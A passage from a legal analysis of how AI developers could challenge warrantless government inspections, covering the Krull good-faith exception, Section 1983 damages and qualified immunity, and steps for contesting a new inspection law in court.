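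O'Connor has the better historical argument, but *Krull* is the law. The first AI developer to be prosecuted after an inspection might therefore persuade a court that the statute was unconstitutional and still be convicted on the evidence inspectors found. *Krull* might not apply to the shorter draft, because it hardly limits inspectors. It would almost certainly apply to a carefully written statute that failed only because a court held that AI is not a closely regulated industry.

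Excluding evidence is also a weaker remedy outside a criminal trial. *Krull* cites a 1976 decision that let the federal government use, in a civil case, evidence that state officers had obtained illegally. A developer facing a civil fine could not count on a court excluding illegally obtained evidence.

### Suing the inspectors

Section 1983, a federal statute, lets people sue state and local officials for violating their constitutional rights. The main obstacle is qualified immunity, which protects individual officials from damages unless the law was already so clear that any reasonable official would have known the conduct was illegal.

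Bruce overcame qualified immunity because the Eleventh Circuit had condemned similar armed raids on a nightclub years earlier. The towing company in *Landau* did not, because the court had declined in Bruce's case to decide how much suspicion is too much for a warrantless inspection, and it held that this open question protected the officers. *Landau* left the question open, so the next officers may be protected too. Zadeh, the Texas doctor, lost his damages claim for a similar reason. Early AI inspections would raise many open questions, which would help inspectors defend against damages claims from the first companies they visit.

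Local governments cannot claim qualified immunity, but they are liable only for their own failures, such as inadequate training. The officers who searched Bruce's shop testified that they had received no training in administrative inspections and relied on common sense.

Most AI proposals would use federal inspectors, whom Section 1983 generally does not cover. In 1971 the Supreme Court allowed a damages suit against federal agents over an unlawful search, but since 1980 it has refused to extend that remedy to new situations. Congress could fix this by writing a right to damages into the inspection law.

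### Contesting a new law

A developer's best opportunity comes early:

1. *Before the first visit.* The company can ask a court to declare the law unconstitutional and issue an injunction against inspections. The Illinois parts dealers did this, and *Patel* confirms that a business may challenge an inspection law as written. A developer whose sites must be inspected twice a year could easily show that the threat was real. It should also ask for a temporary injunction, because the Los Angeles hotel case took 12 years.
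2. *At the door.* If the law sends refusals to court, as the mine law does, refusing gets the company a hearing. If the law imposes penalties first, it may be wiser to let the inspectors in and object in writing, so that the government can't later claim consent.
3. *During the visit.* Staff should record which files the inspectors open and copy, and object when they go beyond the statute, which *Krull* does not excuse.
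4. *Afterwards.* In a criminal case, the company can ask the court to exclude the evidence. It can also seek damages, or the return of what inspectors took, as the caterer in *Colonnade* did with its liquor. For copied files it would need an order to delete every copy, which is harder to enforce. A Florida court ordered the sheriff to return Bruce's property, and years later Bruce testified that the sheriff still had some of his records.
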